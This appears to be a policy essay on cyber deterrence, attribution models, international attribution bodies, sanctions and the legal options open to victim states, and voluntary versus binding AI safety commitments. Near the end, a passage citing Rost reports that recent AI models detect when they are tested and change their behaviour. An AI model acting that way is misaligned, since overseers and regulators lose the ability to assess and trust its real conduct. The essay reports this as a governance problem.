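*Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) models how a coalition's voting rule affects deterrence. In this model, an attacker that would lose three times as much from retaliation as it stands to gain attacks whenever the chance of retaliation is below one in four. A victim that always punishes a proven attacker, but can prove only one case in five, will not deter such an attacker.

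This calculation leaves out the other suspects. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models several possible attackers and one defender. At most one attacker at a time can strike, and only that attacker knows how much it would gain. The defender then receives a signal representing everything it knows about the event, such as the target, the location of the servers and the style of the code. The signal may also suggest that nothing has happened. The defender then decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

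Because the signal is unreliable, the defender can make three kinds of mistake:

- **False alarm.** The defender sees an attack when there was none. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee, which runs the US Democratic Party, reported an apparent Russian attempt to break into its voter database. The party's own Michigan branch had hired the hackers to simulate one.
- **Detection failure.** The defender misses a real attack. When the Stuxnet malware was damaging centrifuges at Iran's nuclear plant at Natanz, the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetence or sabotage by insiders.
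- **Misidentification.** The defender blames the wrong attacker. In 1998 American officials attributed intrusions into military networks to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the traffic seemed to come from. The hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

In the model, the defender gains y, a value between 0 and 1, if it retaliates against the right attacker, and loses 1 − y if it retaliates against an innocent party. It therefore retaliates only if it thinks the probability of guilt is above 1 − y. If y is 0.3, it has to be more than 70% sure.

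An attacker compares its gain with how much attacking raises its risk of retaliation. Only the increase matters, because the defender might punish it by mistake even if it didn't attack.

The defender's suspicion depends partly on how often each suspect attacks. If there are no false alarms, Bayes' rule gives the probability that attacker i is guilty after a particular clue:

probability of guilt = pᵢqᵢ / (sum of pq for all suspects)

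Here p is how often a suspect attacks when it can, and q is how often its attacks leave that clue. To take invented numbers, suppose the clue appears in 60% of B's attacks and 20% of A's, and both attack equally often. When the clue appears, the probability that B is guilty is 60/(60 + 20), or 75%, so a defender that requires 70% will retaliate. If A starts attacking three times as often, the probability falls to 60/(60 + 3 × 20), or 50%. B can now leave the same clue without facing retaliation, although neither B nor the defender's technology has changed.

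B therefore has reason to attack more often, which makes A look less suspicious. Baliga and colleagues show that this escalation has a limit, because suspicion depends on how often the suspects attack relative to one another. If all of them double their attacks, each remains at least as suspect as before. The model has a single equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour.

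A country therefore cannot deal with its adversaries one by one. The Pentagon's 2018 cyber strategy concentrated on China and Russia. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky warn that this tempts other adversaries to attack more. On their model, the extra attacks would also make Chinese and Russian attacks harder to attribute. Hackers' use of AI could strengthen the effect. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) raises the possibility that many attackers will use similar AI tools, in which case the same clue would fit more suspects and be weaker evidence against each.

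### Which improvements in attribution help

Baliga and colleagues prove that some improvements in attribution never increase attacks. One is detecting attacks that the defender used to miss, provided it identifies the attackers correctly. Another is reducing false alarms, because each remaining alarm is then more convincing and more likely to lead to retaliation. A third is detecting more attacks of every kind while remaining equally good at telling the attackers apart.

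A defender can be better off not detecting attacks that it could never attribute to the right attacker. If independent hackers such as the teenagers of 1998 would escape retaliation anyway, detecting their attacks only makes it harder to recognise an attack by Iraq.

Other improvements can lead to more attacks. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, Iran is the defender, Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers, and Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first, Iran misses a third of Israel's attacks. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%. Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but mistakes them for Saudi ones.

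An apparently Saudi attack is therefore more likely to be Israeli, so Iran stops retaliating after such attacks, and Saudi Arabia attacks more. Some Saudi attacks look Israeli, so Iran can no longer be 75% sure that an apparently Israeli attack came from Israel either. In the new equilibrium, Iran never retaliates, and both countries attack at every opportunity.

Seeking too much certainty can also harm a defender. In another example, the United States retaliates two-thirds of the time when it detects what seems to be an attack from North Korean servers, which might be a false alarm. It then discovers a snippet of code that only North Korean hackers use, and learns to find it in a third of the attacks it detects. It always retaliates when it finds the snippet, but when it doesn't find it, it becomes less sure that there was an attack at all and retaliates only a third of the time. North Korea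 responds by attacking at a third of its opportunities, up from a quarter.

Both examples assume that attackers know how good the defender's methods are. A defender that improves them in secret can only gain. Even when attackers know, the defender may be better off overall, because better information makes its retaliation more accurate.

The model also covers false flags. Attackers prefer to imitate a state that attacks often and is easy to detect and identify, because evidence pointing to such a state is more convincing. A defender that becomes very good at recognising one enemy therefore makes that enemy more attractive to impersonate.

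Committing in advance to retaliate helps the defender, but the best policy does not call for more retaliation after every alarm. In 2010, Richard Clarke and Robert Knake proposed holding governments responsible for any attack from their territory, a severe version of due diligence. Baliga and colleagues object that a server's location is weak evidence and that acting on it risks punishing an innocent state. That risk grows as deterrence succeeds, because a larger share of the remaining alarms is false.

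All these results depend on the assumption that a defender who was certain of the culprit would want to retaliate. Baliga and colleagues assume this deliberately, to isolate the effects of uncertainty. Their model can therefore show how weak attribution undermines deterrence, but not that it matters more than other obstacles. The model also leaves out neutral governments, and the argument about norms depends on how they react.

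### The blame game

In *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017) are more sceptical about attribution. In their model, the blame game, one attacker decides whether to strike one victim, and the victim then decides whether to blame the attacker publicly. Blame can include a counterattack or other punishment.

The result depends on whether the attacker is vulnerable, meaning blame would hurt it, and on whether the victim knows this. An attacker may be invulnerable because it has nothing comparable to lose, because the victim does not want to legitimise a kind of attack by copying it, or because nobody can trace the attack conclusively.

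A victim that knows its attacker is vulnerable always blames it. Blaming an invulnerable attacker makes the victim look weak, so a victim that knows it cannot hurt the attacker speaks out only if silence would cost more, for example because the public is angry. A victim that does not know has to gamble. It assigns blame if it thinks the probability that the attacker is vulnerable is above:

(C − n) / (g + C)

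Here g is the gain from blaming a vulnerable attacker, C is the loss from blaming an invulnerable one, and n is the loss from saying nothing. If g is 2, C is 3 and n is 1, the victim has to be more than 40% sure that the attacker is vulnerable before blaming them.

An attacker that is invulnerable to blame always attacks, while a vulnerable one compares its gain, G, with the loss from blame, l. If G is larger, the vulnerable attacker attacks even if it expects blame. If l is larger and the victim is too unsure to risk blaming it, the attacker attacks if it estimates the chance that the victim is knowledgeable at less than G/l. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 4, that limit is 25%.

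The model explains why victims sometimes say nothing. When Israel destroyed a nuclear facility in Syria, Syria did not immediately blame Israel, although it probably knew who was responsible. Syria could not punish Israel, so an accusation would have shown its weakness. The model can also apply to proxies. In 2008 Israel said it would hold Hamas, which governed Gaza, accountable for rockets that another group fired from there. Hamas had much to lose, and according to Edwards and colleagues it usually restrained the group.

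Edwards and colleagues conclude that a victim rarely benefits from getting better at attributing attacks. To deter an attacker, the victim has to reduce the attacker's gains or increase the harm the attacker suffers from being blamed. Baliga and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that better attribution can strengthen or weaken deterrence, depending on which errors it removes and on what the other suspects do.

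The sceptical conclusion seems too sweeping. In the example with a limit of 25%, a victim could stop the attacks by raising the attacker's estimate of its knowledge from 10% to 30%. Better tracing could also make some invulnerable attackers vulnerable, which the model excludes by treating vulnerability as fixed. Edwards and colleagues themselves find that a state with poor attribution is likely to become a victim and might attack first, and that better attribution on both sides could make peace more stable. Their model does show that attribution cannot deter an attacker that has nothing to fear from exposure.

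### Proposals for an international attribution body

A government may be certain who attacked it and still fail to convince other governments. Several proposals address this by having an international body make or check attributions.

In 2014 the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, published *Confidence-Building Measures in Cyberspace*, by Jason Healey and three co-authors. The paper followed a workshop in Sweden with 26 experts from 16 countries, according to the Atlantic Council's *2014 Year in Review*. As Davis and colleagues describe its proposal, a council would try to agree on which state was behind an illegal cyber campaign and would have a formal process for settling the resulting disputes. Its model was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. States would take part, and the council might also have a role in enforcement.

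Microsoft proposed an intergovernmental body on the same model in 2016 and later paid for RAND's study, according to CyberScoop's *International nonprofit would ease work of cyber-attribution*. RAND's researchers nevertheless wanted to exclude governments. Their Global Cyber Attribution Consortium would have 20 to 40 experts from technology companies, universities and research organisations. Its members could come from companies such as CrowdStrike and Microsoft in the United States, Huawei and ZTE in China, and Kaspersky in Russia.

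Davis and colleagues give several reasons for leaving governments out. Governments often refuse to publish their evidence and make accusations for political purposes. As members, they would also try to keep the Consortium away from cases that might expose their own operations. A body without governments also needs no treaty, which could take many years to negotiate.

The Consortium would investigate only at a victim's request and, like the US Supreme Court, would choose which cases to take. The victim would give investigators access to its networks and records under a confidentiality agreement. Governments could volunteer information. Members would first examine the evidence separately, giving less weight to clues that are easy to fake, and then try to agree. After giving the parties time to respond, they would publish their finding with a confidence level and any minority opinion. They could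 not impose or recommend punishment.

ICT4Peace proposes an independent network of organisations to peer-review attributions. This is more modest because the reviewers would check others' existing findings. But they would need to see the evidence, and a government that will not publish its intelligence may not show it to reviewers either.

None of these four proposals has led to a working institution. John Davis, lead author of RAND's study, called it "a first step" in 2017. In late 2023 Kuehn and colleagues were still calling for a shared, transparent attribution process. Since 2018 governments, mainly democracies, have made more joint accusations. Joint accusations carry more weight than a single government's, but they may still be suspected of partisanship.

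The idea has survived. Shany and Schmitt's *An International Attribution Mechanism for Hostile Cyber Operations* (2020) took it up in a law journal. According to the Stimson Center's *Advancing Accountability in Cyberspace* (2024), UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended an "independent multilateral accountability mechanism" for states' malicious use of cyberspace in 2023. The Global Mechanism does not investigate incidents, so it is not such a body.

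### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection to RAND's plan is that governments hold much of the best evidence and guard it closely. Without it, the Consortium might reach the wrong conclusion or none at all. Davis and colleagues accept that some cases will require government intelligence, and say the Consortium should then admit that it cannot decide. But they argue that many cases will not require such intelligence. In 2013 the security company Mandiant linked thefts from at least 141 victims over seven years to a unit of the Chinese army, and published more than 3,000 technical indicators. In 2016 CrowdStrike blamed Russian intelligence services for the theft of Democratic Party emails months before the US government did.

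These successes may give too favourable a picture, since companies are more likely to publish when they have found an answer. Other private investigations got less far. Operation Blockbuster, a coalition of security companies that investigated the attack on Sony Pictures, did not name a state. Mandiant's report also had critics, including Jeffrey Carr, the head of another security company, who said it had not satisfactorily ruled out other culprits or a false flag.

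A mistake by a body that neutral governments trust could do more harm than a mistake by one accuser. The Consortium's safeguards include internal critics who look for faults in draft findings. They would probably catch some errors, but convincing evidence planted by attackers could mislead them too, because every member would be examining the same forgery.

Excluding governments would not necessarily keep politics out of the Consortium. Davis and colleagues recognise that some companies have ties to their governments, and rely on a diverse membership to limit the influence of any one country. But if the experts from Chinese and American companies disagreed about a Chinese operation, the majority and minority opinions could repeat the dispute the Consortium was supposed to settle.

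An accused government may reject the finding in any case. Davis and colleagues reply that a finding can be widely believed even if the accused denies it, and they cite two examples. North Korea denied sinking the South Korean warship Cheonan in 2010, and Russia denied responsibility for the downing of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014. Davis and colleagues think both findings were generally accepted as credible because the investigations were international and the technical evidence was published.

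These cases support the Consortium less than they seem to. Governments led both investigations, and the investigators had physical wreckage to examine. After the Cheonan investigation, the UN Security Council condemned the attack but did not say that North Korea was responsible. An attribution body is meant to get states to take a side, but credible evidence had not persuaded all the Council's members to do so.

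The Consortium also depends on victims wanting their attackers publicly identified. Davis and colleagues would let only victims request an investigation, to protect their privacy and freedom to decide. But the blame game suggests that a victim with no effective response may prefer to stay silent. Such a victim would have little reason to request an investigation, especially if it already knew who had attacked it.

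## The view that consequences are missing, not attribution

James A. Lewis, in a 2022 CSIS paper on accountability for cyber norms, accepts that accountability requires attribution. But he thinks the real problem is that governments may know well enough who attacked them and still choose not to respond. *Beyond Denial*, a Stimson Center report by Siebens and Pytlak (2025), similarly calls deterrence in cyberspace "primarily a question of political resolve".

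### A known attacker and a withheld penalty

The American response to Salt Typhoon fits this view well. In that long spying campaign, hackers linked to China broke into telecommunications companies in the United States and elsewhere. On 17 January 2025, three days before President Biden left office, the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon* (2025) announced sanctions on Sichuan Juxinhe, a Chinese cybersecurity company, and on Yin Kecheng, a Shanghai hacker involved in a break-in at the Treasury. Two weeks earlier, the Treasury had sanctioned another Chinese company, Integrity Technology Group, over the Flax Typhoon campaign.

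The next step would have been to punish the Chinese state. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Trump administration had halted plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over Salt Typhoon to avoid upsetting a trade truce. Under the truce, the United States agreed not to impose 100% tariffs on Chinese goods, and China held off on export licensing for rare earth minerals and magnets. Malay Mail's *Washington pauses punishing Chinese hackers on rare earths deal* (2025) carried the story from Reuters, which could not immediately verify the Financial Times report.

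Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025) reports that the administration had not publicly responded to any of the past year's Chinese attacks on government agencies. Matt Pearl of CSIS told Axios that earlier administrations had also gone easy on China during economic negotiations. The restraint continued in 2026. The Standard's *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs* reports that the administration shelved several security measures, including a ban on China Telecom's American operations, before an April meeting between the two presidents.

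Countries with less economic leverage fared worse. In August 2026 the Justice Department unsealed an indictment of people affiliated with Iran's Mabna Institute, and the Treasury followed with sanctions about a week later, as Starks reported in *Treasury sanctions alleged Iranian hackers as part of ‘economic D-Day’* (2026). In October the Treasury announced sanctions on ten people and one entity that had helped North Korea's government defraud American companies (*Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*). In November the Council of the EU announced sanctions on 30 individuals and two entities, one of them for cyberattacks on government bodies, critical infrastructure and companies in Ukraine, the United States and the EU (*Russia’s FIMI and malicious cyber activities*, 2026).

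Doubt about who was responsible can hardly explain the difference. American officials were sure enough about Salt Typhoon to sanction a company by name. Blaming the ministry required a further finding, but officials reportedly chose not to sanction it because of trade, not weak evidence.

This comparison is an imperfect test, though. Salt Typhoon was espionage, which none of the 11 norms clearly forbids. The sanctions on Iranian hackers were part of a much wider economic campaign against Iran, so the United States might have punished Iran that month regardless of what its hackers had done. The United States also took some action against Chinese hackers when the Justice Department seized the web domains of the contractor QTFY in August 2026. Governments seem to find it easier to punish a contractor than the ministry it works for.

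### Why governments hold back

The norms do not make anyone responsible for responding to violations, and the Security Council did not take up cybersecurity until 2020. A government that responds therefore bears the burden alone, while every other government benefits if the attacker stops. Lewis wants a group of like-minded states to follow the norms themselves and respond to violations together. In September 2019, 28 states promised to work together voluntarily to hold violators accountable.

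Lewis's model is the Western effort in the 1990s to stop China selling missiles. For several years, officials from many countries raised the subject at every meeting with their Chinese counterparts and showed them intelligence such as satellite images. Lewis admits that China is more powerful now. The evidence was also easier to show then, because satellites can photograph missiles but not a stolen database.

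A single operation rarely does enough damage to justify a strong response. Lewis wrote in 2022 that nobody had ever died in a cyberattack and that very few attacks had caused physical destruction. Siebens and Pytlak add that policymakers are often unwilling to impose consequences that would make a difference, because the benefits of deterrence rarely outweigh the drawbacks. If they are right, a government that does nothing may have made a sensible decision, and it is unfair to accuse it of lacking will. Lewis argues that governments are wrong to weigh each break-in separately, because years of Russian and Chinese operations amount to a campaign whose total harm would justify a stronger response.

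Governments also fear escalation. Lewis thinks they exaggerate the risk, because no cyberattack had led to escalation in 30 years. But governments had seldom punished anyone severely in those years, so the record is weak evidence of what would happen if they did.

His recommendation to expose corruption among an adversary's leaders is less reassuring. He notes that Chinese intelligence reacted aggressively when an American news outlet revealed the wealth of a leader's family. Crootof describes what seems to be the same episode. In October 2012 Chinese officials warned the New York Times that its investigation of the prime minister's relatives would "have consequences". Four months later the newspaper disclosed that Chinese hackers had entered its systems, apparently to find its sources. The retaliation was limited, since the hackers could have destroyed the network and did not, but it fell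 on a private company.

Many accusers run similar operations themselves. Siebens and Pytlak write that states avoid punishing espionage harshly because they do not want their own spies punished as harshly. They suspect that the most capable states avoid clear rules for the same reason. This restraint suits countries with strong intelligence services better than it suits their targets. According to the Stimson Center's web edition of the report, many governments in the Global South consider cyber espionage unlawful.

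An accuser's own record can also be used against it. In August 2016, while the United States was deciding how to respond to the theft of Democratic Party emails, a Twitter account associated with Russian state hackers posted a link to hacking tools that had apparently come from a group linked to the US National Security Agency. Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the agency, thought the leak was a warning that someone could prove American responsibility for other attacks, perhaps including attacks on allies. Crootof, who quotes him, points out that it could also have been propaganda or a response to something else.

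### How much certainty is enough

Lewis proposes a standard of proof lower than a court's, "sufficient certainty to justify action", which he describes as a preponderance of the information. He lists 12 questions for a victim to ask. Only a few concern technical evidence or intelligence, while most concern the suspect's interests, its public statements and past conduct, and whether allies have suffered similar attacks.

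The victim does not have to solve every case either. If a state has carried out hundreds of operations over two decades, the victim can use the ones with the best evidence. Lewis also considers false flags uncommon. The most successful one he knows of was a 2015 attack on the French television station TV5Monde. The hackers posed as supporters of the Islamic State, but French investigators soon blamed Russia. Some American officials told him that the larger powers may no longer care whether anyone detects them, in which case exposing them more reliably would achieve little.

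For similar reasons, he rejects an international attribution body. Governments consider it their sovereign right to decide who attacked them, and officials in several countries told him they would not hand that decision to anyone else. Organisations that had considered taking on the role were willing to name North Korea, but became evasive when he asked what they would do if the evidence pointed to China or the United States. He also thinks the comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency fails because a cyber agency would lack its advantages. The IAEA's inspectors rely on a treaty and on the measurable physical properties of nuclear material, and they report to a Security Council that can impose sanctions.

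Lewis's low standard of proof risks blaming a state that someone else has impersonated. A state with a hostile government and a long record of hacking will look guilty on most of his 12 questions before anyone has examined the malware, which makes it the ideal state to impersonate, as Baliga and colleagues' model of deterrence predicts. The questions probably work well for a long campaign with many victims, but less well for a single unusual attack, where the victim has no pattern to compare it with.

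### What a victim state may lawfully do

Crootof explains that a state may always respond in ways that are unfriendly but legal, which lawyers call retorsion. Countermeasures and the use of force need a legal justification because they would otherwise be unlawful.

**Diplomatic protest.** A government can complain, summon an ambassador or expel diplomats at any time. International law requires no particular proof, so the government needs only enough evidence to satisfy its own leaders and any allies it wants to join in. It can complain under norm (c) without knowing who is behind the attack. Protests can also be private. Siebens and Pytlak found that Southeast Asian governments may prefer quiet diplomacy, or name a hacking group without accusing the state it may work for.

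**Indictment.** Prosecutors need the most specific evidence because they have to charge particular people. In the United States, a grand jury must find probable cause, and a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Prosecutors cannot charge a foreign state with a crime, and its officials may have immunity. The accused also usually stay where they cannot be arrested. But indictments can make a case unusually concrete. Lewis notes that American ones often include photographs of the accused government agents.

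**Sanctions.** Freezing a hacker's assets or banning business with a company is normally retorsion. If a sanction would break a trade treaty, the government has to justify it as a countermeasure. American officials can impose sanctions without a trial, so they need less evidence than a criminal conviction requires. In the EU, all member states have to agree to sanctions, and the people affected can ask the EU's courts to annul those that lack a solid factual basis.

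Before a state can take countermeasures against a cyberattack, such as suspending another state's rights under a treaty, it needs proof that the attack broke international law and that the other state is legally responsible. Under the rules Crootof describes, the victim must usually first ask the other state to stop. Its response must be temporary, proportionate and non-violent, and must aim to make the other state obey the law or repair the harm, not to punish it. A countermeasure is illegal if taken after the wrongful act has ended, and many cyber operations are over before the victim discovers them.

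**Disruption.** A government can break into the attacker's systems to shut down a server or block communications, as the United States did to the Islamic State and, briefly, to Russia's Internet Research Agency. The operators need to know which machines the attacker uses and who owns them, but not necessarily who gave the orders. Siebens and Pytlak warn that many offensive operations may be unlawful, and that a pre-emptive operation cannot count as a countermeasure because countermeasures respond to something that has already happened. Attackers also often use machines in other countries. After Chinese hackers attacked Google in Operation Aurora, the company appears to have broken into computers in Taiwan that it believed Chinese entities controlled, which Crootof says may have violated American law. Seizing a web domain with a domestic court's permission, as the Justice Department did with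 QTFY's, avoids most of these problems but works only within the court's jurisdiction.

A state may use force only in self-defence against an armed attack, and most cyber operations are not destructive enough to count as one. NATO members have agreed that many smaller operations might together amount to an armed attack, but they have not said how many or how serious these would have to be.

These rules partly support the political-will argument. The sanctions Washington reportedly dropped would have been retorsion, like those it had imposed on Sichuan Juxinhe, so international law did not prevent them. But the measures governments can use most freely are also the mildest. Lewis thinks targeted sanctions merely annoy the states concerned, though this does not settle whether they have changed anyone's behaviour. A government that wants to act more harshly soon reaches measures that legally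 require better proof.

### The chance of punishment

An example with invented numbers illustrates why someone might put consequences ahead of attribution. Suppose that a victim detects 80% of a violator's operations, correctly attributes 60% of those it detects, and imposes a consequence in 20% of the cases it attributes correctly. The chance that the violator is punished for any one operation is:

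0.8 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.096, or 9.6%

The table shows what happens when the figures change.

| Scenario | Detection | Correct attribution | Consequence | Chance of punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 60% | 20% | 9.6% |
| Better attribution | 80% | 90% | 20% | 14.4% |
| Firmer consequences | 80% | 60% | 60% | 28.8% |
| Better attribution, which also makes leaders more willing to act | 80% | 90% | 40% | 28.8% |
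| Firmer consequences, but attackers hide better | 80% | 40% | 60% | 19.2% |

Raising attribution from 60% to 90% adds less than five percentage points to the chance of punishment, and even perfect attribution would bring that chance to only 16%. Raising consequences from 20% to 60% triples it. This comparison is a little unfair, because it triples the rate of consequences but increases the rate of attribution by only half. Doubling either rate would have the same effect, but attribution cannot double from 60%, whereas consequences could rise fivefold. The political-will argument therefore depends on consequences being as rare as the example assumes.

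The argument is stronger for a long campaign. The chance of detecting an operation and attributing it correctly is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%. If ten operations are independent, the chance of doing this at least once is 1 − 0.52¹⁰, or more than 99%. The victim would then almost certainly have at least one good case, and only its own reluctance would keep it from responding. But the operations may not be independent, because a group that hides one well probably hides the others well too.

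A more serious problem is the assumption that one figure can change while the others stay the same. Leaders who doubt the evidence are less willing to punish, so better attribution should also make consequences more frequent. In the table's fourth row, better evidence doubles the rate of consequences to 40% and raises the chance of punishment to 28.8%, the same as with firmer consequences alone.

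Doubt can also limit what determined leaders achieve. Suppose they act only on strong evidence, and only half of the correctly attributed cases provide it. Unless attribution improves, they can impose consequences in at most 50% of those cases, and the overall chance of punishment cannot exceed 24%.

Punishment can also affect attribution. Attackers who expect penalties have more reason to use proxies and plant false evidence. In the last row, which represents this case, correct attribution falls to 40% and firmer consequences lose much of their effect. But a government that intends to punish an attacker has more reason to pay for a thorough investigation.

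The American response to the theft of Democratic Party emails shows how hard it is to separate doubt about attribution from reluctance to act. According to Crootof, the United States had information by July 2015 that the Russian government had entered the party's networks, but it did not publicly blame Russia until October 2016. In December it imposed sanctions on four people and five Russian entities, expelled 35 suspected intelligence operatives and closed two Russian compounds. Crootof thinks victims hesitate partly because they are unsure which responses are legal and wise. She also cites two other legal scholars, Eric Talbot Jensen and Sean Watts, who suggest that uncertainty about attribution matters more than uncertainty about the law. In the case of Salt Typhoon, the reported obstacle was unrelated to uncertainty about attribution or the law.

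### Punishing on contested evidence

The example leaves out innocent states. A victim that fails to identify the attacker may blame nobody or blame the wrong state. Suppose it blames the wrong state in 10% of the cases it detects, and is as willing to punish that state as it would be to punish the real attacker. At the original rate of consequences, the victim punishes an innocent state in 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1.6%, of operations. If the rate of consequences rises to 60%, this becomes 4.8%. The increase triples both wrongful and correct punishments, and only better attribution can improve the ratio between them.

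The harm from a mistaken attribution depends on the response. Countermeasures against the wrong state are normally unlawful, although Crootof notes a minority view that excuses an honest and reasonable mistake. She also warns that states judging their own cases tend to interpret the law in their own favour, even in good faith, and that a system of self-help favours powerful states.

Mistakes can also discredit the norm. If a government cites norm (f) to justify punishing a rival and the evidence later proves unsound, other states may conclude that the norm is a pretext for attacking the accuser's enemies. They may conclude the same if the evidence is sound but secret, or if accusers punish Iran but spare China for similar conduct. Siebens and Pytlak emphasise resolve, but they also recognise this danger. They call for common standards of evidence and want governments to specify which rule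 an attacker has broken, which governments often don't do in public accusations. They also write that accountability is "nigh impossible" if nobody can determine who is responsible.

Lewis offers a partial answer, arguing that governments rarely knowingly make false accusations because a government caught doing so would lose credibility. He would have the victim first consult its allies and present its initial conclusions to the accused state. The victim would then privately warn that state of specific retaliation. It would carry out the threat only if the attacks continued, while publishing its evidence and explaining why the response was proportionate.

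This procedure would catch some mistakes, because allies may hold contrary evidence and the accused has a chance to reply. It offers less protection against a good forgery, and it may not persuade states that distrust the whole alliance. A government that is only fairly sure of its case would do better to choose a response it can reverse. It can lift sanctions or readmit an expelled diplomat, but it cannot undo the harm if it disables a server that a hospital in a third country turns out to rely on.

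## Should the commitments stay voluntary or become law?

It is not in itself illegal for a state to break a cyber norm or for a company to break a safety pledge. Binding rules would change this. Governments, companies and campaigners disagree about whether the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks, and they often make the same arguments about states as about AI companies.

### The case for voluntary rules

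At the UN, the United States has been a leading defender of voluntary norms. According to EU Cyber Direct, an EU-funded research project on cyber diplomacy, American diplomats have typically opposed making the norms binding and called discussion of it "premature". They argue that technology changes too fast for binding rules to be the best way to deal with immediate threats, and that governments should first carry out the norms they have already agreed on.

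Legislators have the same problem with AI. As Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that technological progress and "elusive" consensus had "rendered obsolete" the proposals a House task force on AI had published less than two years earlier. By contrast, signatories can revise a voluntary commitment as soon as they agree on new wording.

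President Trump gave reporters another reason when he said that outsiders find it very hard to get into such complex models. On this view, only the people who build a model understand it well enough to police it.

Some supporters see voluntary rules as preparation for law. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the pledges an "important bridge to government action". In their view, companies would find out which tests and controls work, and legislators could then copy those without passing a bad rule that is hard to change.

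Voluntary rules can also attract more participants. Every UN member state endorsed the cyber norms, whereas a treaty binds only the states that ratify it. A promise made in front of competitors and customers may also have some force even if no court can enforce it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A company known for breaking its word might lose business to one that keeps it.

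The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, favours self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) calls the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 "in many ways a positive step", but says it leaves questions unanswered. In June 2026 Trump signed an order on government access to frontier models before their release. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft would have made this vetting mandatory. Londoño is warier of government involvement, and warned of potential abuse if officials help decide who gets the strongest models first. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) describes the resulting policy as voluntary cooperation that focuses more on cybersecurity and national security than on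 wider AI safety.

The argument about participation is stronger for states than for companies. A government that dislikes a treaty can stay out of it, but a company cannot opt out of a statute in a market where it does business. Companies can stay out of voluntary AI pledges, and some of the largest have. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the 2026 White House accord, and Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call six weeks later.

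### The case for binding rules

Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said after the White House meeting that reducing AI's risks requires legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" that drive unsafe decisions. In such a race, a company that keeps its promise could lose ground to competitors that break theirs.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Two rival companies have each promised to spend a month testing a new model before releasing it. The table gives the profit each would make.

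| | B tests | B skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 6, B earns 13 |
| **A skips the tests** | A earns 13, B earns 6 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

If B tests, A earns 13 by skipping and 10 by testing. If B skips, A earns 8 by skipping and 6 by testing. A therefore earns more by skipping, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both skip and earn 8 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept their promises.

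A penalty can change the result. If F is the penalty and p is the chance that someone discovers the breach, keeping the promise pays when the expected penalty is larger than the most a company can gain by skipping, which here is 3:

p × F > 3

The penalty F has to be more than 12 if the chance of discovery is one in four, but only more than 4 if the chance is three in four. F could be a fine or the profit lost when customers leave, so the example alone does not prove that companies need a law.

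Defenders of voluntary rules can also point out that the same companies face this choice with every new model. Suppose each company keeps testing until the other skips a test, then stops testing for good. A company that skips gains 3 now and loses 2 on every later release, so keeping the promise is worthwhile if the company values each release at least 60% as highly as the one before. This works only if rivals notice the breach, and it works less well if a company believes that its next model will settle the race, because later releases then count for little.

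Both sides therefore rely on someone finding out when a company breaks its commitments. Customers cannot punish a company for skipping tests if they don't know it skipped them. A law can make discovery more likely by giving investigators the power to demand documents and question staff. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, had to score the 2023 pledges from what the companies had chosen to publish.

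Advocates of binding rules also object that companies can rewrite their own promises. The White House pledges of 2023 changed scope within two months, and any company can replace its safety policy with a weaker one when the old one becomes inconvenient. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier* quotes Representative Lori Trahan, who wants the law to require the largest companies to publish safety frameworks, comply with them and submit to third-party audits. She also wants federal and state regulators to be able to enforce and update those requirements. California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* reports that the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit, asked Congress to make the government's review of new models mandatory because the group expects large companies to cut corners.

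Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six ways of governing AI and calls the companies' voluntary commitments the weakest design, even though they are what governs the most capable systems. Rost's test of accountability requires that outsiders can observe conduct, and that a competent body can demand an explanation and impose consequences. The American medical device regulator meets all three requirements. It reviews devices before sale, publishes summaries of its decisions, collects reports of harm and can order recalls.

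Rost, who rated all the cases alone, warns that they cannot show why frontier AI scores badly. Companies may have designed weak rules, or the systems may be harder to oversee. The paper also gives a reason to expect less from legislation, which is that recent models can detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. Even if a law forced a company to hand over everything, including its model weights, the regulator would still not know how the model behaves outside tests. By contrast, the medical regulator has mostly reviewed narrow programs whose performance its staff can assess.

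### Russia's proposal for a cyber treaty

Russia first raised information security at the UN in 1998 and has proposed a treaty several times since. It published a draft convention in 2011, and in 2023 it submitted an updated concept with several partners, including Belarus and North Korea.

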